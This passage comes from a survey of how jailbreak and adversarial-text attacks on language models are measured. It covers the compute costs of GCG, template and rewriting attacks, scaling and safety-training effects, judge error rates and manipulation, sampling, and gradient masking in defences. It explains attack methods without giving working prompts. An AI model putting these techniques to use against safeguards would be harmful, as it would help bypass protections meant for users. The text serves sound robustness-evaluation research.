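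| Qwen3 4B | never (36%) | 3.8 (98%) | 2.6 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 23 (67%) | 5.5 (75%) | 3.0 (83%) |

The Tulu 3 rows follow one model through its training. The base model has learned only to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and the last stage (RLVR) on tasks whose answers a program can check. All three attacks succeed on every request against the base model, but GCG takes 6.4 times as much compute as templates. The model is most robust after SFT and becomes easier to attack over the last two stages, with template success rising from 50% to 90%.

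Neither GCG nor rewriting reaches 50% success on the SFT model, so they can't be compared by how much compute they need to reach that rate. Rewriting's average efficiency on that model is seven times that of GCG.

From the 0.5B to the 7B version of Qwen2.5, the compute needed to reach 50% success rises 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that model size protects much better against attacks that need a lot of compute than against those that need little. However, much of the contrast comes from the judge, which uses the same compute for every target and accounts for most of the compute in a template attempt. By the formula, a GCG step takes 4.8 times as much compute on the larger model, and a template attempt only 1.1 times as much. The rest of each increase must come from the number of steps, which is about four times as high for GCG and 2.5 times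 as high for templates.

Without the judge, every step would take about 14 times as much compute on the larger model, and the two increases would be roughly 58-fold for GCG and 35-fold for templates. Size would still slow GCG more than templates, but by a much smaller margin. Whether the judge belongs in the total depends on the attacker. An attacker who reads the responses doesn't need one, but an automated attack needs some way to recognise success, though a smaller model might be enough.

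### When safety training made GCG stronger

SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B with additional safety training by reinforcement learning. The training lowered the success rate of rewriting from 98% to 75% and barely affected templates, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. GCG's success rate also rose from 28% to 63% on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 requests that partly overlaps with HarmBench. Whether the training appears helpful or harmful therefore depends on which of these two attacks an evaluator uses, rewriting or GCG.

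Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training data, which consisted of adversarial prompts in natural language and contained nothing like GCG's suffixes. That would explain a lack of improvement against GCG more easily than a rise of 31 points. Another possible explanation is that the SafeRL model handles requests followed by odd punctuation badly, even when the punctuation hasn't been optimised, because the suffix starts as 20 exclamation marks and ten steps can change at most half of them. Testing both models on unoptimised suffixes would help to distinguish between these explanations.

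Under the rewriting attack, the original model is more robust at low compute and the SafeRL model is more robust at high compute, so the comparison depends on the budget even for a single attack. The type of request also matters. Under the template attack, the compute needed to reach 50% success on the SafeRL model varies about fivefold between categories, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least.

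An attacker can also use less compute by searching on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised suffixes on Qwen2.5 0.5B and tried them on Qwen3 8B, the tenth model. The suffixes worked on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The success rate rose quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off, so further search on the small model would probably have added little.

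The ten-step limit matters most for the GCG results. These runs test only half a percent as many candidates as an ordinary GCG run, so their curves show just the beginning of the attack. "Never" in the table means that the attack did not reach 50% within ten steps. The attack's lower success rate on the 7B model could reflect a slower start, and a longer run might close the gap. Ten steps is closer to normal use for rewriting and templates, since PAIR's designers aimed for success within about 20 queries.

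### How success grows over a longer attack

Howe and colleagues measured how attack success grows with compute across a much wider range of model sizes. They tested Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion, mostly as classifiers. The tasks included classifying spam and film reviews, choosing the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and deciding which of two words is longer.

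They express attack compute as a share of the compute used to pretrain the target. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ FLOPs, so for one GCG step with $B$ candidates the share is roughly

$$\frac{(B+3)\cdot 2NL}{6ND} = \frac{(B+3)L}{3D}.$$

Attack compute and pretraining compute both scale with model size $N$, so $N$ cancels in their ratio. Every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, so a given number of attack steps takes the same share of pretraining compute for all of them. With 128 candidates and a 300-token email, one step takes about 4 parts in 100 million of that compute. Larger models always take more FLOPs to attack in absolute terms.

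Success grew smoothly with compute. Howe and colleagues fitted a straight line between the logarithm of the compute $\kappa$ and the logarithm of the odds of success, where $\rho$ is the success rate:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b.$$

With a slope of $a$, ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of success by $10^a$. If an attack succeeds on 10% of inputs, a tenfold budget would raise this to 53% with a slope of 1, but only to 26% with a slope of 0.5. Two models with the same success rate at a small budget can therefore have very different rates at a large one.

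Larger models usually had smaller slopes, so additional compute helped the attacker less, but there were exceptions.

| Attack and models | Slope falls with size | No clear trend | Slope rises with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Pythia | Spam, film reviews, helpfulness, harmlessness | Passwords, word length | |
| RandomToken, Pythia | Spam, film reviews, helpfulness, harmlessness, passwords | | Word length |
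| BEAST, Pythia | Harmlessness | | Spam |
| GCG, Qwen2.5 | Spam | Harmlessness | |
| BEAST, Qwen2.5 | Harmlessness | | Spam |

On the spam task, larger Pythia models gained an advantage against GCG as the computing budget grew but lost ground against BEAST, so the effect of a larger budget depends on the combination of model, task and attack.

At a fixed attack strength, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it did better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. The trend was more regular for Qwen2.5 chat models on harmful requests, where each larger model was more robust than the last. Howe and colleagues suspect the trend was more regular there because the chat models had received safety training, and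 larger models learn more from each example of it.

### When the defender also spends more

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training examples and then trained the classifier on a mixture of 1,000 clean and attacked examples. Before this training, an attack on a Pythia spam classifier that used 0.0001% of the model's pretraining compute succeeded about 50% of the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

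Success still rose smoothly with attack compute after adversarial training, so the defence mainly increased the compute needed to find failures. Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute GCG needed to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On a logarithmic plot of attack compute against training compute, the slope was below 1 for every model size, so doubling the training compute less than doubled the attack compute needed. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only 41% more compute.

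The slope compares rates of growth, but not how often each side has to spend compute. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker has to run a new search for each input unless one suffix works on many. Larger models also took more compute to attack for a given amount of adversarial training, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues.

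Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the same data to estimate how much training compute a defender needs, as models grow, to hold the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack at 10% or less. On spam, for eight Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, the compute needed grew with parameter count $N$ as $N^{0.60}$, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large needed about four times as much. Pretraining compute grows in proportion to $N$ in this family, so defence compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

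The exponents for film reviews, passwords and word length were lower, between 0.35 and 0.49. But small models trained for up to 60 rounds and large ones for as few as five, and the attacks used in training grew stronger more slowly for the small models. Canale notes that this probably inflated the compute used for the small models and made the exponent look too low. Among the four smallest models, which shared a schedule, the estimate was 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87. The attacker's compute was also fixed, so the result doesn't show how much compute a defender would need against an attacker who uses more each year.

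### Counting calls instead of FLOPs

FLOPs are a poor measure of effort for an attacker who uses someone else's model through a paid service. The attacker usually can't know how many FLOPs a call takes, and the provider may limit the number of calls or suspend an account that sends many suspicious requests. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares 11 attacks that need no gradients by their calls to the target model, and counts calls to any helper model separately.

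The ranking of the attacks depended on how many calls to the target model were allowed. Within five calls to Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that uses a helper model to build a tree of candidate prompts succeeded on 60.5% of requests, while one that only makes random changes to the prompt succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, the random-change attack did better, with 96.0% against 91.5%. The method that needed the fewest target calls overall, about four on average, used many helper calls to prepare each one, so it would have looked much less efficient if both kinds of call had been counted.

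Computation and number of calls can give very different measures of the effort behind a gradient attack. An attacker who runs GCG on a private copy of a model may use $10^{17}$ FLOPs and then send the finished prompt to the public service in a single call, the fewest any attack can make.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, combine success and cost in one number. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one scores

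$$1 - c\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of additional steps it took, $N$ is the largest number allowed and $c$ is 0.2. The cost-adjusted success rate is the average score. They computed it for GCG with a limit of 250 steps, for PAIR with a limit of 20, and for an attack that rephrases the request once.

| Model | GCG, before and after | PAIR, before and after | Single rephrasing |
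|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54.0%, 45.3% | 17.0%, 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0%, 39.0% | 31.0%, 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 53.0%, 45.1% | 60.0%, 48.0% | 60.8% |

On Mistral, PAIR is six points ahead of the single rephrasing before the adjustment and slightly behind after it. With $c = 0.1$, PAIR would score 27.9% and stay ahead. PAIR always used all 20 steps, so it lost exactly a fifth of its score on every model, the maximum possible, and the adjustment doesn't reflect how quickly it first succeeded.

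For GCG, $K$ is the step at which the best suffix appeared, although the search continued to step 250 and an attacker could not have known in advance when to stop. Each attack also has its own $N$, so 20 PAIR steps and 250 GCG steps receive the same maximum penalty, even though each GCG step evaluates many candidates. Reporting the success rate and the number of steps separately would be more informative than the combined score.

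### Possibility or cost

Researchers disagree about whether a robustness test should limit the attacker's compute. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether each of twelve defences can be broken and leaves aside how hard that is. It assumes, as is usual in computer security, that the attacker knows the system's design and has ample computing power. If compute were limited, a defence could look strong only because the evaluator stopped the attack early.

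Computational difficulty can be a real protection, as in cryptography, where breaking a good cipher would take more computation than any existing technology can supply. But a defence that fails after a group of ordinary GPUs has run for a day is far weaker. Attacks also need less computation as search methods improve. For example, an estimate of the computation needed based on AutoPrompt would have greatly overstated how hard Llama 2 was to attack once GCG was available.

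Ehghaghi and colleagues argue for measuring the effort an attack takes. If almost every model fails under a sufficiently long attack, testing only whether an attack can succeed gives them all the same result and doesn't help anyone choose between them. Attacks have a 100% success rate against both a model that complies on the first attempt and one that complies on the tenth, though the second takes ten times the effort. Security engineers have also long estimated a system's work factor, the effort needed to break it, because real attackers have limited money and prefer easy targets. On this view, a defence succeeds if it makes attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, even if the model can still fail. Menon and Cheng add that a longer attack on a live system gives its operator more chances to notice and intervene.

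Measuring how much computation an attack uses is helpful, but the result is only an upper bound on what the best attack would need. Like accuracy under attack, it can overstate a model's robustness, and it can become outdated as soon as someone publishes a better search method. Text that successfully attacks a model keeps working until someone changes the model.

How much the compute matters also depends on what a success is worth to the attacker. The GCG runs of Ehghaghi and colleagues took 3 to 10 GPU hours for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. A full-length run with the usual settings would take perhaps a few hours. Neither would deter someone who badly wants one harmful answer, so for dangerous requests the possibility of failure matters more than a 20-fold difference in compute. A spammer who wants to get a million different emails past a filter would need 50,000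 GPU hours at three minutes each, which could well cost more than the emails would earn, unless one suffix worked on many of them.

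## What counts as a successful attack

An attack's success rate depends on which edits the attack may make, which output it optimises for, and who or what judges success. Changing any one of these can move the rate by tens of percentage points, even with the same model and budget.

### Edits that keep the right answer

Character edits by Ebrahimi and colleagues that fooled a news classifier lowered people's median accuracy by less than two percentage points. At least three crowd workers categorized each of 600 news stories, half of them edited. The classifier had been right about all the originals and wrong about all 300 edited versions. The test is fairly coarse, though, because the workers disagreed with the official category on about one unedited story in eight.

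Replacing a whole word changes the meaning much more easily than changing a single character, so Ebrahimi and colleagues set strict rules for word-level attacks, which left them with only 41 successes. The old and new words had to be close in meaning, measured as a cosine similarity above 0.8 between their embeddings. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The new word also could not be another form of the old one. In some of the 41 successes, the attack replaced a mildly positive word in a negative review with a stronger one, such as "good" with "terrific". The review was still clearly negative, so the classifier's new answer was a real error.

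Words with similar embeddings can have different meanings. Roth and colleagues explain that words used in similar contexts end up close together, including opposites such as "fast" and "slow". Many attacks therefore use adjusted embeddings that push opposites apart. Whether some well-known attacks count as successful depends on how strictly the rule requires replacements to preserve meaning. In the translation example from the beginning, a strict rule would exclude changing "100°F" to "102°F" but would allow replacing "over" with "above".

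### Limits that match human judgement

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, distinguish four kinds of limits on edits. An edit may have to preserve the meaning, keep the grammar correct, change few characters, or go unnoticed by readers. Which limits matter depends on the attacker's purpose. A student who wants to fool a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, while people who share an illegally copied document may not care that it looks altered.

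They then examined TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms and doesn't use gradients. People used a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree", to rate whether its edits preserved the meaning. The average rating was between 3.05 and 3.41 on three collections of reviews. In one case, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's output changed from positive to negative, and many readers would also judge the edited text to be negative.

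Morris and colleagues used further ratings to find limits that people would accept. They raised the minimum similarity between each original word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between the original and altered sentences, and added a grammar checker. They kept the same search method and target model, BERT.

| Task | Success with original limits | Success with stricter limits |
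|---|---|---|
| Whole film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity accounted for most of the drop. On film review sentences, removing it raised the success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the limit on sentence similarity raised the rate to 28.7%, and removing the grammar checker raised it to only 11.6%.

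BERT may be less robust to harmless edits than the right-hand column suggests, because a similarity threshold rejects some good synonyms along with the bad ones and the attack could not rephrase a sentence. However, even with an average rating of about 4, some individual edits may change the meaning.

Loose limits can also make a search method look better than it is. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than an older attack based on a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates candidate texts. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits, the genetic algorithm did slightly better. Its success rate was 12.0% against TextFooler's 10.6% under the strict limits and 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose ones, but it used at least 40 times as many queries.

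Even people find it hard to fool a classifier without changing the meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers tried to fool a classifier by replacing words by hand while keeping the text natural and its sentiment the same. They fooled it 49% of the time, but other people judged that only 58% of those successes had kept the original sentiment. Counting only those, about 28% of the attempts succeeded.

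### Limits on added text

Researchers often place no limit on the meaning of a suffix. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adapts GCG so that edits to a question must pass a check for unchanged meaning. The paper also includes an attack that adds at most three tokens after the question, and it assumes that these tokens don't change the meaning. This assumption is reasonable for meaningless tokens, but three tokens can add a condition or a negation.

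Another option is to limit how unusual the text may be. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, use a very simple language model that counts how often each token follows another in about a trillion tokens of text. For eight tokens $w_1, \dots, w_8$, the perplexity is

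$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/7},$$

where $P(w_i \mid w_{i-1})$ is the estimated probability of a token given the one before it. If each token had a probability of 1 in 1,000, the perplexity would be 1,000. The limit was 38,276, chosen so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. It is a loose limit. The model used Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and guessing uniformly among them would give a perplexity of 32,000, which is within it.

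Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten models, using 300 harmful requests. Nearly all the suffixes that GCG found without the limit exceeded it. When the search was kept within the limit from the start, GCG's average success rate fell only from 28% to 24%. An attack that replaces tokens by random search and uses a prompt template fell from 89% to 82%. The rewriting attack PAIR, which already produces fluent text, stayed at 13%. The drops were larger on Llama-2-7B, where GCG fell from 36% to 24% and random search from 82% to 63%. With a stricter limit that rejected 5% of ordinary text, random search's success rate on that model stayed around 25% or lower.

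The same limit is much stricter in some languages than in others. It rejected 0.3% of the harmful requests in English, but 29.0% of their German translations and 68.7% of their Finnish ones, because the counts came from a mostly English collection. A Finnish test with this limit would therefore exclude many ordinary sentences along with the garbled suffixes.

An attack can also produce token sequences that no user could enter. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that widely used versions of GCG often fail to exclude such sequences. They also found that GCG's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable choices of token filter, conversation formatting and numerical precision.

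### A fixed phrase as the objective

For a classifier, the loss is closely tied to whether the attack succeeds. With two classes, the classifier is wrong whenever the right answer has a probability below 50%, meaning a loss above $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. With four classes, a loss above $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, guarantees an error, and a loss below $\ln 2$ rules one out. Between those values, the result depends on how the other three classes share the remaining probability.

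GCG has no such guarantee when it attacks a chat model. Its loss measures only the probability of a fixed opening phrase that signals agreement, while success depends on the whole response. If $O$ is the event that the response starts with the phrase and $S$ is the event that it complies with the request, then

$$P(S) = P(O)\,P(S \mid O) + P(\text{not } O)\,P(S \mid \text{not } O).$$

The search raises $P(O)$ and ignores the other factors. Suppose a model never complies without the phrase. With one suffix, it produces the phrase 90% of the time but complies in only 20% of those cases, so the attack succeeds 18% of the time. With another suffix, it produces the phrase 50% of the time and complies in 60% of those cases, so the attack succeeds 30% of the time. GCG would select the first suffix because its loss is lower, 0.11 against 0.69, even though it succeeds less often.

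Boreiko and colleagues saw similar behavior in Gemma-7B, which soon gave the target phrase a high probability but often refused straight after it. This happened only when the model's standing instructions (its system prompt) told it to be safe. Random search succeeded on 46% of requests against Gemma-7B, compared with 82% or more against each of the other nine models.

The opposite error occurs when a model would comply in words other than the target phrase. Beyer and colleagues point out that nearly all the standard target phrases follow one template. A model that normally agrees in another style is harder to push toward such a phrase, so it can look more robust than it is. A misplaced whitespace token in the target also lowered GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B by 28%.

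The suffix with the lowest loss may fail even when an earlier one would have worked. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) tested LLaDA, a model that fills in a whole response over several passes instead of writing from left to right. When the attack put its tokens before the prompt, the share of attacks that found a working prompt at some point was 11 percentage points higher than the share whose final prompt worked. Menon and Cheng keep the lowest-loss suffix in their GCG runs, but they also warn that it may not succeed.

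A suffix can also overfit to the request used in the search and fail on others. The shared suffixes described earlier probably had a similar problem, since they did worse on new inputs as they got longer. For untargeted attacks, loss and output divergence can give different results. In the experiment by Chan and colleagues, the gap between chosen and random tokens grew when measured by loss but not when measured by output divergence.

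Some evidence suggests that longer searches do little to make responses more harmful. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* reports that many common search methods hardly changed the distribution of harm scores from an automatic judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated responses from different stages of several attacks, and rated those from later stages no more harmful than earlier ones. But they rated only responses that a judge had already flagged as harmful, so a search could still have made such responses more common.

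One remedy is to include a judge's verdict in the objective, as a variant called GCG-REINFORCE does. The search can then find responses that fool the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the judge JailJudge scored a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B higher than a harmless one 64% of the time for ordinary GCG and 48% of the time for GCG-REINFORCE. Guessing would give 50%.

### Checking for refusal phrases

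The simplest way to judge a response is to look for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". If none appears, the attack counts as a success. This check is fast and repeatable, but it counts nonsense and harmless evasions as successes. It can also miss a harmful answer that opens with an apology.

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this check with GPT-4o's verdicts on the same kinds of attack. They used the standard AdvBench set of harmful requests and a set of harmful coding requests.

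| Model | Requests | Success by refusal phrases | Success by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Coding | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coding | 80.6% | 63.4% |

The choice of check affects comparisons as well as success rates. Llama-3.2-1B was 12 points more vulnerable on coding requests by the phrase check, and almost 24 points more vulnerable when GPT-4o judged the responses. A modified version of GCG raised success on AdvBench from 68.7% to 73.6% by the phrase check, but made no clear difference by GPT-4o's judgments.

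For GPT-OSS-20B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, the phrase check was useless because the reasoning rarely contained the expected phrases. GPT-4o judged 4.0% of the AdvBench attacks successful. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, which could account for some of the gaps between the two methods' results in the table.

### How a judge's errors change the rate

Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of requests, and the judge correctly flags 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 5% of the failures. Out of 1,000 requests, the attack succeeds on 100, and the judge flags 90 of those. It also flags 45 of the 900 failures. The reported success rate is therefore 13.5%, and a third of the reported successes are false.

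Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags, the expected reported rate is

$$\text{reported} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha).$$

With the same judge, a true rate of 50% would appear as 47.5%, so a judge's errors can make weak attacks look stronger than they are and strong attacks look weaker. False positives can also hide much of a defence's benefit. If a defence cut the true rate tenfold, from 10% to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 13.5% to 5.85%, a little more than twofold.

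An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the formula for $\alpha$. In the example, $(0.135 - 0.05)/(0.90 - 0.05)$ recovers the 10%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported rate by the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. In the example, this correction gives 9%, because it removes the false positives but does not restore the ten successes the judge missed.

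Boreiko and colleagues measured these error rates on 2,000 responses from four models. Two people labelled each response without knowing which attack or model had produced it, and a response counted as a success only if it was harmful and relevant to the request. The last two columns show the results of applying the formula to the measured error rates.

| Judge | Failures wrongly flagged | Successes missed | Reported if the true rate is 10% | Reported if the true rate is 50% |
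|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, researchers' own instructions | 10% | 6% | 18.4% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, JailbreakBench instructions | 3% | 42% | 8.5% | 30.5% |
| Llama 2 13B, trained for HarmBench | 4% | 18% | 11.8% | 43.0% |
| LlamaGuard 7B | 8% | 52% | 12.0% | 28.0% |

The first two rows use the same model with different instructions, yet one gives more than twice the success rate of the other when the true rate is 10%. LlamaGuard misses more than half of the successes, but its estimate in that column is still close to the true rate because its false positives nearly offset the misses. Agreement with the true rate on one test is therefore weak evidence that a judge is accurate.

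Using the same judge for two models doesn't make the comparison fair if the judge's error rates differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the true success rate is 50% for both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On one model, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the other, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the reported rate is 60%.

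Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million responses and found that the choice of judge changed the measured success rate by up to 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. Small test sets add further uncertainty. If attacks succeed on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Testing more requests would narrow this interval but would not reduce the judge's bias.

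### Judging responses to attacks

Judges can do much worse on responses to attacks than their published accuracy suggests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four models under five attacks and tested four judges on a selection of these, half of them harmful. The HarmBench judge was right on 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B to plain harmful requests, and on 58% of those from Gemma-27B. In the test by Boreiko and colleagues, the same judge was right 92% of the time.

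Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the responses. Another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged all 6,642 as harmful, so the test left out the plain refusals that make up most responses and are easy to judge. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful, or 22% (the paper appears to swap the percentages for harmful and harmless). The result is good reason to distrust a reported success, but it doesn't mean that judges are right only half the time on all responses, and it can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed.

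A response's style can sway a judge even when its content is the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style could raise the share of harmful responses that a judge missed by up to 24 points. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judge models which of two sources was safer, and apologetic wording alone shifted their preferences by up to 98%. Combining several judges helped but did not remove the effect. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

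Attackers can also write text to manipulate a judge. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* with judges that grade translations, code and other work. The attacks raised the scores of deliberately poor answers. How well a judge resisted depended heavily on its model and its instructions.

Even a perfect judge needs a definition of success, and definitions differ. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Many of those responses would not count under a definition that required practical danger. The requests themselves may also be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered only one a clear violation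 of the policy it was meant to test, so a model that answers the other nine has not obviously failed.

### One response or many

In many GCG tests, the model generates one response per request by greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token, even though deployed chat models usually sample.

Two models that each comply 20% of the time on average can have different attack success rates, depending on how responses are sampled. One model might always comply with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest, while another has a 20% chance of complying with any request. With one sampled response per request, both have a success rate of 20%. If an attack counts as successful when any of 20 responses complies, the first model's rate is still 20%, but the second's is almost 99%. Under greedy decoding, the second model's rate could well be 0%, because it is more likely to refuse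 than comply on every request.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* reports that sampling raised success rates by up to 37 points for the same amount of computation, and that it could change which model looked safest. The effect also appears outside harmful requests. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), attacks on models that generate sequences of game moves succeeded more often when the models sampled from their most probable tokens than when they decoded greedily.

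Comparing success rates based on different numbers of responses per request can be badly misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison on Llama 2 13B in which GCG succeeded on 31% of requests and an attack that only varied the sampling settings succeeded on 89%. GCG had one response per request, while the other attack had 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising. If each response had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of 392 succeeded.

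They also sent the same 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack. They sampled 50 responses per request at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and the model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attacks in the original study had reached 88% with about as many tries, though with a different judge.

Extra responses also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of ten harmless responses about 40% of the time, and at least one of 50 about 92% of the time. Responses to the same request tend to be alike, so real errors are probably correlated, and the chance of a false flag may rise more slowly.

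Best-of-N, an attack that randomly changes characters in a request and may try 10,000 versions, is especially prone to this problem. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest success rate of any attack before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more likely that at least one is really harmful.

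## What goes wrong when a defence is tested against one gradient attack

To defend their news classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained it on stories that HotFlip had altered, then attacked it with HotFlip again. For comparison, they trained other copies on random character changes and on worst-case noise added to the character embeddings. The test covered all 7,600 test stories, allowed only flips, and counted any wrong answer as a successful attack.

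| Training | Errors on unaltered stories | HotFlip's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise in the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's flips helped most, but the attack still succeeded on more than two thirds of the stories. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the test using a stronger search than the training did. To save time in training, they computed one gradient per story and made all the flips that looked best at once. The test used beam search, with new gradients after each flip. Testing with the faster search would almost certainly have made the classifier look more robust than it was.

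Even 69.32% is a lower bound, because an attack can miss sentences that are breakable. In exhaustive tests by Huang and colleagues, HotFlip missed about nine in ten of the breakable sentences on a classifier trained against it.

A defence can pass a test against one gradient attack without being robust. It may make the gradients useless or add random steps that disrupt the search. It may detect a by-product of the attack, such as unnatural text. Or its designers may have trained it on the attack used in the test.

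### Gradients that reveal nothing

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradients uninformative without removing the inputs that make the model fail. A simple change to a two-class classifier can cause this. Suppose the classifier scores the right label 3 points higher than the wrong one. The right label then has a probability of about 95% and the loss is about 0.05, so HotFlip can estimate how each token replacement would change the loss.

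Multiplying both scores by 100 on every input doesn't change which is higher, so the classifier gives the same labels and its robust accuracy is unchanged. But the gap between the scores grows to 300 points, and the wrong label's probability falls to about $10^{-130}$. Ordinary software rounds the right label's probability to 1, which makes the loss and its gradient zero. HotFlip then gives every replacement the same estimate, so it has no basis for choosing one.

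Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that masking was common among defences for image classifiers. They described three causes: steps with no usable derivative, randomness in the defence, and so many stages of computation that the gradient shrinks almost to zero or grows out of control.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that claimed to resist white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks overcame six of these completely, cutting their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly overcame the seventh, which kept 55%. The two defences that did not mask their gradients both used adversarial training, and they kept accuracies of 47% and 15%. These numbers come from different datasets and attack limits,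 so they can't be used to rank the defences.

Text classifiers can have the same problem. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) made a film-review classifier overconfident without changing any of its answers. Its accuracy under TextFooler, the synonym attack described earlier, rose from 17.82% to 54.35%. When they corrected the confidence during the search and tested the resulting texts on the overconfident model, accuracy fell back to 17.82%.

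Switching to an attack that doesn't use gradients is not enough to rule out masking. TextFooler, for example, guides its search by measuring how the model's probabilities change after each edit. An overconfident model's probabilities barely change, so this search loses its guidance too.

Overconfidence can also arise by accident. One form of adversarial training that Raina and colleagues tested, adapted from work on images, appeared to raise accuracy under TextFooler to 56.54%. After the correction, accuracy was 18.36%, hardly better than with no defence. The best ordinary adversarial training method helped slightly more, reaching 22.36%, so a researcher comparing the uncorrected scores would have picked the weaker defence.

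Some gains remained after the correction. A different change to the training raised accuracy from 18.79% to 26.83%, with confidence corrected in both cases. These experiments used classifiers related to BERT, so they don't show how often overconfidence makes tests of chat models misleading.

### Random steps in the defence

Some defences randomly alter the input before the model processes it, or add random noise inside the model. The same text then gives a different loss each time, which is a particular problem for attacks such as GCG that pick the best of many measurements.

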